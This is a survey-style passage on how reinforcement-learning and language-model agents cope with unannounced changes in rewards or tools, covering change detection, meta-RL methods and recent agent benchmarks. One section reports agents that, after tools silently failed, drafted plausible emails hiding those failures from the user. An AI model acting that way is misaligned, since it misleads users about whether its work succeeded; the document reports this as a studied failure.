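BADA does not keep a library of past policies. After an alarm, it rewards the policy for moving away from its behaviour just before the change. This can speed up learning in a new mode, but it doesn't guide the agent back to an older policy when an earlier mode returns.

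| Method | Evidence | Reward-only changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-mode learning (Choi and colleagues) | Movements between states | All of them |
| RL-CD | Errors in predicted rewards and next states | Changes too small to raise the error score much |
| MBCD | Likelihood of rewards and next states | New rewards that differ little, when there are many state variables |
| Context Q-learning | States, rewards and next states | Rewards that swap between equally common actions |
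| BADA | Sequences of states, actions and rewards | Changes that its network doesn't preserve |

All five also miss case two unless the agent probes, and Padakandla and colleagues recommend occasional random actions for this reason.

### Errors in a library

**Duplicate modes.** An overly sensitive detector stores the same mode several times, so each copy learns from only part of the data. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2023) ran MBCD's detector on a smoothly varying signal with no clear boundaries. A slight increase in sensitivity produced 34 change points. Duplicates show up in the logs as a mode count that keeps rising, with many modes that the agent uses briefly and never again. An engineer can check for them by running one mode's records through another mode's model. If that model predicts the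 records as well as the first mode's own model does, the two modes are probably duplicates.

A method can also remove duplicates automatically. In *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022) start with more modes than they expect to need and delete those that the model predicts will rarely be active. When they allowed up to 10 modes in a task with two true ones, the third most likely mode had a long-run probability below 1%. Their modes differ only in dynamics, so this method can't separate reward modes.

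Merging two modes does no harm if one policy suits both. MBCD used the same model for HalfCheetah with and without wind and lost little reward. The method of Ren and colleagues merged full and half motor strength in a pole-balancing task and still solved it. But suppose action A gives a reward of 0.8 in both modes, while B gives 0.4 in one and 0.95 in the other. If the library merges the modes and the agent samples B equally often in each, its estimate for B settles at 0.675. It then always chooses A and loses 0.15 a step whenever B is better. In the merged mode's log, B's rewards would stay at each of two levels for long stretches, whereas random noise would scatter them around a single level.

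An agent can switch back and forth between two stored modes when the true rewards lie between them. For example, option A might give a reward with probability 0.8 in one stored mode and 0.2 in the other, while its true probability is now 0.5. If the agent can observe A's result whichever option it chooses, it sees rewards and failures equally often, and a CUSUM counter with a threshold of five triggers a switch about every 30 steps. Raising the threshold to 10 increases the interval to about 110 steps, but the library still needs a third mode. In the log, short stays alternate between the same two labels, and neither model predicts well for long.

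**False resemblance.** An agent may reuse the wrong policy when the part of the reward function it has observed matches a stored mode but the rest has changed. For example, if A's reward falls to 0.2 as it did before, the agent switches to B. If B's reward has meanwhile fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, A is still the better choice. In the log, this failure appears as a quick, confident match followed by lower rewards than the mode produced in the past. The agent should therefore keep testing a match after accepting it. In this example, a CUSUM test on B's rewards would detect the mismatch after about 31 choices, by which time the agent would have lost about 3 in reward.

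Much of an agent's old data may still be valid even when its old policy is wrong. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) studies how an agent can reuse observations when only a few entries in the reward function or dynamics have changed. It assumes that the agent knows when each change occurs.

Even when the agent matches modes correctly, it can also introduce errors into the library, because it stores data under the old mode until it detects a change. If 8 of every 100 records stored for mode A come from the next mode, A's stored average settles at 0.752 instead of 0.8, however often A returns. Gafni and colleagues prove that even small errors of this kind can add up when a learner keeps reusing the same data. Their algorithm therefore limits the total influence of each stored block. It also splits the observations alternately into two halves,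 using one to choose which blocks to reuse and the other to estimate the average, so that the same noise doesn't affect both steps.

An agent that can observe what distinguishes the modes may not need a library. Hamadanian and colleagues train a single policy on recent experience while limiting how much its actions change in past situations that clearly differ from recent ones. In a small grid, a trap occupied the central square for 12,000 rounds of training and then vanished. The agent could see whether the trap was there. An ordinary learner took about 2,000 rounds to recover the shorter route through the centre, while their method recovered it almost at once. The method cannot identify which past behaviour to preserve if the agent's observations don't reveal that the reward function has changed.

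## Agents trained to infer the current reward

A policy library contains only what the agent has learned since deployment, so the agent still needs a full round of learning for each new reward mode. In meta-reinforcement learning, engineers do this training before deployment. They train one agent on many tasks with different rewards or dynamics, until it can behave well in a new task using only a short record of recent actions and rewards. For the two-option example, they might use thousands of bandits with random reward rates for A and B.

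In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe an outer loop that trains the weights across tasks and a nested inner loop that adapts to a single task. They also note that training needs much more data than ordinary reinforcement learning and that the resulting agent may do worse on tasks unlike the ones it trained on.

### Recurrent agents

The simplest design uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gives such a network the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task starts. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to maximise total discounted reward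 over all episodes of a task.

This objective has no explicit term for exploration, but *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it still makes exploration worthwhile, because identifying the task early raises the rewards in later episodes. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits, which differed only in their rewards, and on random Markov decision processes, which differed in both rewards and dynamics. They compared it with methods designed by people for these problems.

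| Problem | Total reward, RL² | Total reward, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 options, 100 steps | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| Bandit, 50 options, 500 steps | 438.9 | 463.7 |
| Random decision process, 10 episodes | 156.2 | 150.2 |
| Random decision process, 100 episodes | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 |

RL² did best on short tasks and fell behind on long ones. On the hardest bandit, the same network matched the Gittins index, the best method, when the researchers trained it to copy its choices. The network could therefore represent a good strategy, but the outer loop hadn't found it.

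Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues developed a very similar agent in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). After 20,000 training episodes on two-option bandits, its regret was lower than that of UCB and Thompson sampling, but not lower than that of the Gittins index. (Thompson sampling draws a random guess about the reward rates from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true.) The agent did no better than chance when the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, so an agent of this kind can't adapt after deployment unless it still receives rewards.

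### Volatility and reversals

In those tests, each task stayed the same until the reset. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on bandits that changed during an episode. The two options had reward rates of p and 1 − p, and p jumped often in some 100-step episodes and rarely in others. The network could infer the type of episode only from its rewards. It had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling with one assumed rate of change, and a learner with the best constant learning rate, 0.5. A simple learning model fitted to the network's choices had a higher estimated learning rate in the episodes with frequent jumps.

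Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues repeated this in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), using a task from an experiment in which people had learned faster when reward rates were unstable. The network also learned faster when reward rates were unstable, with its weights fixed. About 37% of its units tracked how unstable the rewards were. Suppressing the two units that tracked this most closely slowed the network's learning, which is evidence that they helped set the learning rate.

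In another simulation, a target appeared on the left or right of a screen. Only one side gave a reward, and the rewarded side switched from time to time. After a single unexpected result on one side, the network also changed its prediction for the other side, before observing a new reward there. Earlier recordings from monkeys showed the same pattern in dopamine neurons, which respond to unexpected rewards.

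These results depend on a link between the options. Either the two reward rates always added up to 1 or exactly one option gave a reward, so an agent could infer the value of one option from the results of the other. In case two of the running example, A's rewards carry no information about B, and training only on linked options would have given a network no incentive to learn to probe.

Meta-training can teach an agent to give up immediate reward for information when the tasks require it. In another experiment from the 2016 paper, one of ten options gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh option gave at most 1, but the exact amount identified the best option. Over five steps, choosing the eleventh option once and then the best one four times yields an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. Searching the other ten one at a time yields an average total of 11. The trained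 network chose the eleventh option first and then stayed with the best one.

### Agents with an explicit belief

A recurrent network's hidden state may represent its uncertainty about the task, but nothing in the design requires it to. Other agents compute a belief, which is a probability for each possible task, and give it to the policy as an input. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, write the exact belief as

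P(task w | history) ∝ P(w) × product over steps of P(reward, next state | state, action, w)

where P(w) is how common task w was in training. Each observation multiplies the probability of every task by how well that task predicted it. The formula assumes that the same task produced the whole history. Computing it exactly is usually impractical, so the agents approximate it with neural networks.

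PEARL, introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), infers the current task from recorded experience. *TIMRL* (Qi, Li and Huang, 2025) summarises the calculation. A network turns each recorded step (state, action, reward and next state) into a normal distribution over a hidden task variable z, and the product of these distributions gives the belief about z. Training favours beliefs that help the policy earn reward and penalises those far from a standard starting belief. The agent draws one value of z from the belief, acts as if it were correct, adds the new data to its record and draws again. A later method for drifting preferences is also called PEARL but is unrelated.

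PEARL multiplies the distributions from each step, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so its belief doesn't depend on which observations are recent. Suppose z is the speed at which a robot should run, and each step's distribution is equally wide and centred on the correct speed. After 50 steps with a target of 1 and 10 with a target of 2, the belief centres on about (50 × 1 + 10 × 2)/60 = 1.17. The belief would reach the midpoint of 1.5 only after 50 steps at the new target.

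VariBAD, from Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, updates its belief with a recurrent network at every step. The belief is a mean and a variance for each number in a short description of the task. During training, a second network uses this description to predict past and future rewards and states, which forces the description to contain what distinguishes the tasks. The training objective is

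total reward + λ × (accuracy of the predictions − size of the changes in belief)

summed over the steps, where λ sets the balance between the two parts. After deployment, the agent needs only the belief network and the policy.

VariBAD's policy receives the whole belief instead of one guess drawn from it, so it can learn how uncertain it is and when more information would help. Zintgraf and colleagues tested this in a grid with a goal in an unknown cell, so only the reward function differed between tasks. An agent that drew one possible goal at a time kept crossing cells it had already ruled out and needed six 15-step episodes to match an agent that knew the goal. VariBAD searched more systematically and matched the agent that knew the goal from the third episode, while the best possible strategy took two episodes.

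### The cost of assuming a fixed task

Humplik et al. and Zintgraf et al. both define the belief for a task that doesn't change. If the task changes, all the evidence gathered before the change counts against the new task.

Suppose choosing A gives a reward with probability 0.8 in the first reward mode and 0.2 in the second, and the agent keeps choosing A. We can express its belief as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first mode's probability to the second's. Each reward adds 1.39 to the log-odds and each failure subtracts 1.39, the same size as the CUSUM scores for A. In the first mode, the log-odds therefore rise by an average of 0.83 per step.

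If the agent starts with no preference, its log-odds average 50 × 0.83 = 41.6 after 50 steps. When A's reward probability falls to 0.2, the log-odds drop by 0.83 a step on average, so they take another 50 steps to return to zero. CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting its total drop below zero, but the log-odds of an agent that assumes a fixed task have no such limit.

Now suppose the agent assumes a 1% chance of a switch at each step. If p is its probability for the first mode, then before each new observation it replaces p with

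0.99 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

This probability can't exceed 0.99, so the log-odds before an observation can't exceed log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, however long the first mode has lasted. If the log-odds fall by 0.83 a step, they reach zero in 4.6/0.83 = 5.5 steps, or about 6.

B yields 0.4 in both modes, so it becomes the better choice when p falls below 1/3. The last column of the table shows how many consecutive failures after a long run of rewards would make the agent stop choosing A.

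| Assumed chance of a switch per step | Log-odds before A falls | Steps to return to zero | Failures in a row before leaving A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (50 steps in the first mode) | 41.6 | 50 | 31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | at most 9.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | at most 4.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | at most 2.2 | 3 | 2 |

The switch rate an agent assumes matters much less than whether it allows for a switch at all. An agent that assumes one switch in 10,000 steps when the true rate is one in 100 needs only about five extra steps. Assuming too many switches makes the agent abandon A too easily. While A still gives a reward with probability 0.8, four failures in a row occur by chance about once in 780 steps, and two in a row about once in 30.

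Allowing for a switch also makes the agent retest A after leaving it. After four failures, an agent that assumes a 1% chance of a switch moves to B with p at about 0.20. B's rewards are the same in both modes, so they provide no evidence, and the assumed chance of a switch moves p back towards one half. After about 30 steps p passes 1/3, and the agent tries A again. An agent that assumes a fixed task would never go back, because nothing it observes at B would change its belief.

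A recurrent agent can learn a rule similar to this one from the rewards if tasks switch during training, as in the bandits with jumping reward rates, so the engineers don't have to write it in.

### Forecasting the next task

Some changes follow a pattern that an agent can use to prepare. TRIO, from Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli (2021), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity*, describes each task by a few numbers, such as a target speed, which stay fixed within an episode. It works as follows:

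1. **Train on many starting beliefs.** The engineers choose a random mean and variance for the task's numbers, draw a task from that distribution and let the agent practise. One network learns to estimate the task from the starting belief and the agent's experience, and the policy learns to act on that estimate.
2. **Estimate each task after deployment.** At the end of an episode, the first network estimates the numbers that described it.
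3. **Forecast the next one.** TRIO fits a curve through the estimates so far, using a Gaussian process, a method that also gives the uncertainty of its predictions. The forecast becomes the starting belief for the next episode.

The weights stay fixed, and the engineers don't need to know in advance how the tasks will change, but they do need the true numbers for every training task. They also train the first network with some wrong priors, because its forecasts will sometimes be wrong.

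Poiani and colleagues tested two versions. One gives the policy the whole belief, as VariBAD does, and the other uses Thompson sampling.

| Test | What changed | Result for TRIO |
|---|---|---|
| Minigolf, friction rises and falls smoothly | Dynamics | The whole-belief version matched an oracle that had the correct starting belief |
| Minigolf, friction builds up until staff repair the course | Dynamics | Hit the ball too hard after each repair, then recovered within a few episodes |
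| HalfCheetah, target speed follows a smooth curve | Rewards | Beat all rivals, with the Thompson-sampling version ahead |
| HalfCheetah, target speed jumps from 0.15 to 1.125, then to 0.75 | Rewards | Reward fell only after the first jump |
| Four-legged robot, goal moves in a circle | Rewards | Both versions beat all rivals |
| Four-legged robot, goal jumps to the opposite side | Rewards | Reward fell, then recovered in a handful of episodes |

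In the HalfCheetah test with jumps, the second jump did no harm because of the order of the target speeds. The agent identified the new target of 0.75 while it was still accelerating towards 1.125.

The researchers compared TRIO with VariBAD, RL² and MAML, which adapts by updating its weights. Even after training on the current task, MAML did clearly worse than TRIO in minigolf. VariBAD began each minigolf task with gentle shots to measure the friction, which wasted strokes when the friction was high. RL² did better than VariBAD on HalfCheetah, where the researchers had added a penalty of 10 for missing the target speed by more than 0.5. They suggest that VariBAD's network had trouble predicting this sudden penalty.

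VariBAD and RL² started every task with no information from earlier ones, so they had neither a forecast nor outdated evidence. The experiments therefore show that a good forecast is useful, but they don't show that TRIO recovers faster than an agent that carries an outdated belief across an unannounced change. A forecast from a smooth curve is also least reliable at a sudden jump. Poiani and colleagues suggest adding a change detector to discard the old estimates.

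LILAC, which Xie, Harrison and Finn introduced in 2020, also infers hidden task variables and learns how they change from one episode to the next. Poiani and colleagues point out that LILAC assumes the next task depends only on the current one. If a goal moves back and forth along a line and is now in the middle, its position alone doesn't show which way it will move next. TRIO can infer the direction from the goal's earlier positions.

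### Changes in the middle of an episode

TRIO and LILAC treat the task as fixed within an episode, so the agent knows that changes can occur only between episodes. A continuously running agent may have no such boundaries. SeCBAD (2022) therefore maintains a belief about how long the current segment has lasted, much like the run length in Bayesian change detection. For each possible length, it infers the task using only the data from that segment.

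In the earlier example, the robot's target speed was 1 for 50 steps and then 2 for 10. Suppose SeCBAD assigns a 90% probability to the current segment being 10 steps long and 10% to it being 60 steps long. Its average estimate of the target speed is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.17 = 1.92, whereas averaging all 60 steps gives 1.17. SeCBAD can do this without a list of reward modes, but it needs enough evidence to detect that a new segment has begun.

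TIMRL instead uses a transformer network to classify recent experience as one of a fixed number of task types. Each type has its own normal distribution over z, and the policy receives a value of z from the chosen type's distribution. The transformer learns from labelled examples, so the engineers must know the type of every training task. TIMRL has to choose one of its existing types, whereas MBCD can create a new mode when none of its models fits.

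Qi and colleagues tested TIMRL on simulated robots whose goals could change at any step. These changes affected only the rewards. They compared TIMRL with PEARL and with CEMRL, an earlier method for tasks that change.

| Test | Types identified correctly | Reward compared with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of goal: direction, speed or flipping | About 60% after the first round of training, 95% after five | Above CEMRL in some tests; PEARL failed to learn |
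| Two kinds of goal in one episode | About 95% | Learned faster than CEMRL |
| Three kinds of goal in one episode | About 80% | Learned faster than CEMRL |

When the researchers replaced the transformer's choices with random ones, the policy learned slowly or not at all, so identifying the type matters. However, an average accuracy of 95% doesn't show how quickly TIMRL reacts to a change. If goals changed every 100 steps, a transformer that was wrong for only the first five steps after each change would also average 95%.

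### When deployment differs from training

Researchers usually test these agents on new tasks from the same family as the training tasks. Humplik and colleagues, for example, trained on 100 tasks and tested on 1,000 others. However, a deployed agent can encounter a reward function from outside that family.

Wang and colleagues tested this directly in 2016. Networks trained on bandits whose options had linked reward rates did well on other linked bandits, including some with smaller differences between the options. When the rates were independent, they did worse than a network trained on independent rates. In case two of the running example, an agent that had learned that the two rates add up to 1 would infer from A's rate of 0.8 that B's rate is 0.2. It would have no reason to try B after B's rate rose to 0.95, and it would miss out on an average reward of 0.15 per step indefinitely.

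TRIO still outperformed its rivals under a milder mismatch, when Poiani and colleagues trained it on minigolf courses with friction of up to 2 and tested it on one where friction reached about 2.2. This test went only slightly beyond the training range of a known property of the dynamics, which is much easier than adapting to a new kind of reward.

The length of the training episodes also affects how much an agent explores. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B has risen to 0.95, and finding out takes 10 probes. If B hasn't risen, the probes lose 10 × 0.4 = 4, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If it has, the agent gains 0.15 on every remaining step, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 a step. Probing is worthwhile only if at least 107 steps remain. An agent trained to maximise reward over 100-step episodes would correctly learn not to probe, and because its weights are fixed, it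 still wouldn't probe in a deployment of 10,000 steps, where probing would be worthwhile.

Engineers can avoid this by training on longer runs in which individual options change without warning, but RL² did worse relative to other methods as tasks got longer. Run and Ding found in 2026 that many evaluations of agents that adapt through context still measure performance on new tasks or with longer histories. Neither test requires the agent to recover when a reward change makes its earlier evidence misleading.

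## Language-model agents whose rewards or tools change mid-session

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools by a program called a harness. The harness gives the model its instructions, runs the tool calls it writes and adds the results to its context. The model's weights stay fixed during a session, so the agent has to adapt in context. Most language models have had more general training than the recurrent agents in the previous section, and only a test can show how well they track a change.

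Old successes stay in the agent's record after they stop being relevant and can outweigh recent failures for a long time, as in a plain average. Engineers can't set a forgetting rate for a language model, so the weight it gives to recent failures depends on its training and on how the record is arranged.

The services an agent depends on can change without notice. *ParetoBandit* (2026), which describes a system for dividing requests among language models, gives the example of providers that silently update the models behind their interfaces.

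### Tools that silently stop working

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to study how people handle unannounced changes. A person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, which changes during the test. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that most of the language models tested made more perseverative errors (sticking to the old rule) than other errors, while people made fewer.

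Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, turned this into a test for agents with tools. In each turn, a simulated user asks the agent to schedule a meeting. The agent has 15 tools for finding a free slot, in three groups of five. All 15 take the same inputs and return the same kind of output, but only one group works at a time. Tools in the other groups return a bare failure message. The test runs as follows:

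1. Group 1 works for turns 1 to 15, and group 2 works for turns 16 to 40.
2. After turn 40, Ye copies the session into three branches. Group 1 works again in one, group 3 works for the first time in another, and group 2 keeps working in the third, which serves as a control.
3. After turn 65, the two branches that changed each divide into three again, and these run to turn 90.

The branches share a record until they divide. If an agent calls failing tools just as often in the control, the latest shift can't be the reason.

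Ye ran 16 sessions with each of four models and measured completed turns and target share. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working slot-finding tool, uses the required supporting tools and takes no forbidden action. Target share is the fraction of slot-finding calls that go to the working group of tools. The table gives completed turns, then target share, for turns 41 to 65.

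| Model | Group 2 keeps working | Group 1 works again | Group 3 works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98%, 52% | 100%, 52% | 87%, 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94%, 86% | 75%, 53% | 66%, 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100%, 40% | 99%, 82% | 60%, 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80%, 70% | 74%, 74% | 39%, 23% |

### Completing a task without committing to the working tools

After the shift to group 3, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns, but three-quarters of its slot-finding calls went to groups that no longer worked. In about half of those turns, it called tools from all three groups. It also spread its calls across groups in the control, so the shift increased an existing tendency.

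Completing every turn doesn't prove that an agent has adapted. An agent that called one tool from every group in every turn could complete them all without detecting any shift. Over 25 turns it would make 50 failed calls, while an agent that changed groups after a failure would make one or two. The extra calls protect against a tool that fails unexpectedly, but they take time and use up rate limits.

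DeepSeek had settled on group 2 before turn 41 in 12 of its 16 sessions, and when it failed to call group 3 in those sessions, it went back to group 2. MiMo had settled on group 2 in only two sessions, so its failures come mostly from never finding a stable choice rather than from being unable to leave one.

In one MiMo session, the agent made eight calls to tools in groups 1 and 2 after group 3 had become the working group. It clearly misattributed the failures to a lack of morning slots and drafted an email asking for other days. In a DeepSeek session, the agent kept using group 1 through both changes. After two failed calls, it took a time from a tool for comparing time zones and drafted the message anyway. In both cases, the user would have received a plausible email with no sign that the slot-finding tools had failed.

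Ye also ran a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8. After the shift to group 3, it completed 99% of its turns with a target share of 34%, much like GPT-5.5. When group 1 started working again, the model sent 97% of its calls there. Later versions of both models exist, so these rates may be out of date.

### Telling the agent to switch

Ye's overall score multiplies the target shares from all the periods after turn 15, so an agent must commit to the target group after every shift to score well. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14. Its score rose to 0.86 when Ye added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently, switch groups as soon as it failed and avoid mixing groups in one turn. This is close to the best possible result, because an agent that made one call at a time, left a group at its first failure and guessed which of the other two now worked would score about 0.87.

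With the instruction, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's only from 0.25 to 0.32, so using it doesn't remove the need to test each model.

In a few sessions, Ye replaced the bare failure message with one that described the tool as temporarily unavailable, but the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek barely changed. GPT-5.5 could evidently follow a good switching rule, but it didn't adopt one by itself, even with the clearer message.

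The instruction also suits this test unusually well because each tool either always works or always fails, so a single failure proves that something has changed. In the two-option example, where rewards are random, an agent that left an option after every failure would spend only 75% of its steps on A before any change. It would lose 0.1 reward per step, or 1,000 over 10,000 steps, which is as much as an agent would lose by ignoring A's fall for 5,000 steps. With random rewards, the instruction should therefore require several failures in a row before the agent switches.

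### Why tool reliability is only a proxy for reward

The user in Ye's test wants the same thing throughout. The shifts change what happens after a tool call, which is part of the dynamics, and the agent receives success and failure messages instead of a numerical reward. If the user started to prefer afternoon meetings, every tool would still work and no failure message would reveal the change.

The completion measure also does not penalize failed calls. If the operators paid for each call, GPT-5.5's tendency to call several groups would look worse, and an agent that completed slightly fewer turns with far fewer calls might be preferable.

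Every shift in the test also makes the current tools fail, as in case one of the running example. The test has no equivalent of case two, where the agent's usual choice keeps working but another becomes better.

### Replacing the rewards in the history

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether language models use rewards. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task repeatedly, with up to 10 earlier attempts in its context. The tasks were programming problems and a text-based science simulation. Alongside the earlier attempts, the researchers showed the model their true scores, inverted scores that made the worst attempt look best, random scores or no scores.

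In all four conditions, the model did better than it did with no history, and the gains were similar. It did slightly worse with inverted scores than with true ones on the programming problems. An agent that learned mainly from rewards should have done worse with inverted scores than with no history.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave each model the same five attempts under every condition and changed only the scores. They tested six models on 60 programming problems each, for 360 model-problem pairs. The history with true scores did not help in 213 pairs. In 133 it helped, but random or inverted scores worked at least as well. Only 14 pairs were reward-sensitive, meaning that true scores gave a better result than either kind of false score.

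The figure of 14 is a rough measure. If scores had no effect and results never tied, true scores would come out best by chance in about 49 of the 147 pairs that improved, or one third. The actual count is lower, which suggests that many results tied, perhaps because the model solved the problem equally well whatever scores it saw. Such problems can't be used to test whether a model uses rewards.

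Showing Qwen3.5-9B a list of 10 earlier programs, without scores, raised the share of its answers that matched one of them from 16% to 34%. The worst program made up 0.7% of answers when the model hadn't seen any of the programs, 2.5% when it was shown with its true low score, and 3.0% when it was labeled the best. The scores therefore influenced the model in the right direction, but had less effect than seeing the program. Moving the best program to the end of the list had a larger effect, raising its share of answers from 3% to 13%.

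A language-model agent might keep repeating old attempts after a reward change, even if an operator corrected all their scores. In one experiment, labelling every attempt a failure reduced the share of repeated programs only from about 31% to 27%, and telling the agent to try something different had almost no effect. Replacing the programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong reduced the share to about 12%.

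These results apply to raw histories, in which the attempts appear in full, and to small and mid-range models. The largest open model had 9 billion parameters, and the closed models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Rewards also matter unusually little in programming tasks, because the problem statement already describes a correct answer, whereas in a bandit task only the rewards distinguish one option from another.

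### Rarely trying the other option again

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had language models play two-option bandits. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each played 200 games of 100 steps under each setting. In one version, the options' reward probabilities stayed fixed at 0.75 and 0.25.

With the least random setting for generating answers, DeepSeek changed options after 2% of unrewarded choices, Gemini after 1% and GPT-4.1 after 10%. Nothing in the game changed, so this rigid behaviour earned them total rewards of about 73 or 74, close to the 75 that an agent would average by always choosing the better option.

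Switching this rarely would slow adaptation after a change. If DeepSeek kept switching after 2% of failures when A's reward probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2, it would take about 62 steps on average to try B, while a well-tuned CUSUM would raise an alarm in about 8. In case two, where A still fails only 20% of the time, the average would be 250 steps. A long run of failures might make the model switch sooner, but this experiment couldn't show whether it would.

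Making the answers more random isn't a good substitute for deliberate probing. At the most random setting, Gemini left an option after 51% of failures, but its total reward fell from 74 to 50. The models in this study are old, and they had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, on a choice between two options with reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The probabilities swapped at step 50. In some runs, Centaur never adapted and kept choosing the option that had become worse, although its training data had included similar reversals.

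### Keeping an update but answering with the old value

Operators can avoid the detection problem by telling the agent about a change, but the old instruction usually stays in its context. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the term "stale binding" for answering with a value that has since been updated. For example, an agent might still plan gluten-free meals after the user has changed the request to Mediterranean ones.

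In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to give the current value of a variable that was repeatedly reassigned in a long text. It answered almost perfectly when the text contained no reassignments but did worse as old values accumulated, so the length of the text alone didn't explain its errors. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable.

Even when Qwen answered with an old value, its internal activations still contained information about the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the current value from those activations. In these cases, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 85%.

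The researchers trace the problem to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the context contributes to the next word. In their simplified model, the chance of answering with a value equals its share of the attention. If the current value receives four times as much attention as any single old one, the model answers correctly 80% of the time with one old value, but only a third of the time with eight. In Qwen, old values did receive more of the attention when the model answered wrongly.

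Newer models handle simple updates much better than older ones. When 256 old values came before the current one, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 tests, even when it could reason briefly, while GPT-5 answered all 36 correctly. In planning problems with revised constraints, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases.

Models still made errors when the history was complicated. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the current state, such as which parcel was in a particular slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus 4.8's responses reached the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state. This task is much harder than remembering one new instruction because it requires following a long chain of dependent moves.

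### Recognising a change without working out what to do

Agents can also bring outdated assumptions from their training. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks in a computer terminal. They took tasks that a model could solve and changed something its solution relied on. For example, they might make a folder read-only if the solution saved a file there. The goal stayed the same, and each task remained solvable.

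On the easiest set of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84% on the original versions to 53% on the changed ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 97% to 75%. GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than Kimi 2.6 (95% versus 93%) but fewer of the changed ones (62% versus 75%). Success on the original tasks was therefore a poor predictor of success on the changed ones. These rates don't show how often ordinary changes cause failures, because the researchers kept only changes that broke a working solution.

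In about 80% of their attempts, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised that something was different. GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% of attempts, but Grok did so in only 47%. The models that adapted poorly retried failed commands more often.

When the task instructions described the change, the models recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. This was a better result than Ye's clearer error message produced, perhaps because the agents learned of the change before forming a plan. Each environment in the terminal tests was already altered when the session began and stayed that way, so the agents never had to abandon an approach that had worked earlier in the same session.

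### Editing the history

The simplest way to correct stale binding is to restate the current value just before the agent needs it. Guo and colleagues tested this with updated preferences on seven small models. Accuracy rose from 38% to 88% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 98% in Mistral-7B, but only from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. Redirecting Llama's internal attention towards the current value raised its accuracy to 89%. Both remedies depend on a separate program that already keeps track of which value is current, so they suit announced changes but not silent ones.

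To handle unannounced changes, an agent can store what it learns as rules that later evidence can contradict. *EvoBelief* (2026) tested such a memory in a small grid world with keys and locked doors, where the world's rules changed without notice partway through. The agent ran experiments to check its stored rules and discarded those that failed. In one run, it learned that holding the blue key was enough to open a door. It dropped this rule within three decisions of finding a counterexample and later tested a more precise version. In every run used to develop the method, performance had returned to at least its earlier level by the last dozen episodes.

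If an agent draws a wrong rule from its experience and stops testing that rule, it can do worse than if it had kept only a raw record of what happened. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a game in which an agent using Claude Opus 5 failed once to combine two gems and concluded "never combine tier-3 gems." It then treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated the same plan. This is a single example, and the rules of the game hadn't changed, but an agent that behaved this way would also miss an improvement like the one in case two.

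### Training agents to adapt

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times and training reinforces the attempts with above-average reward for that group. After training only on ordinary terminal tasks, the model solved 11% of the changed test tasks. When half of its training tasks were changed versions of the others, it solved 29%. Also training it to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting or diagnosing, raised this to 38%. Success on unchanged tasks also rose, from 57% to 64%.

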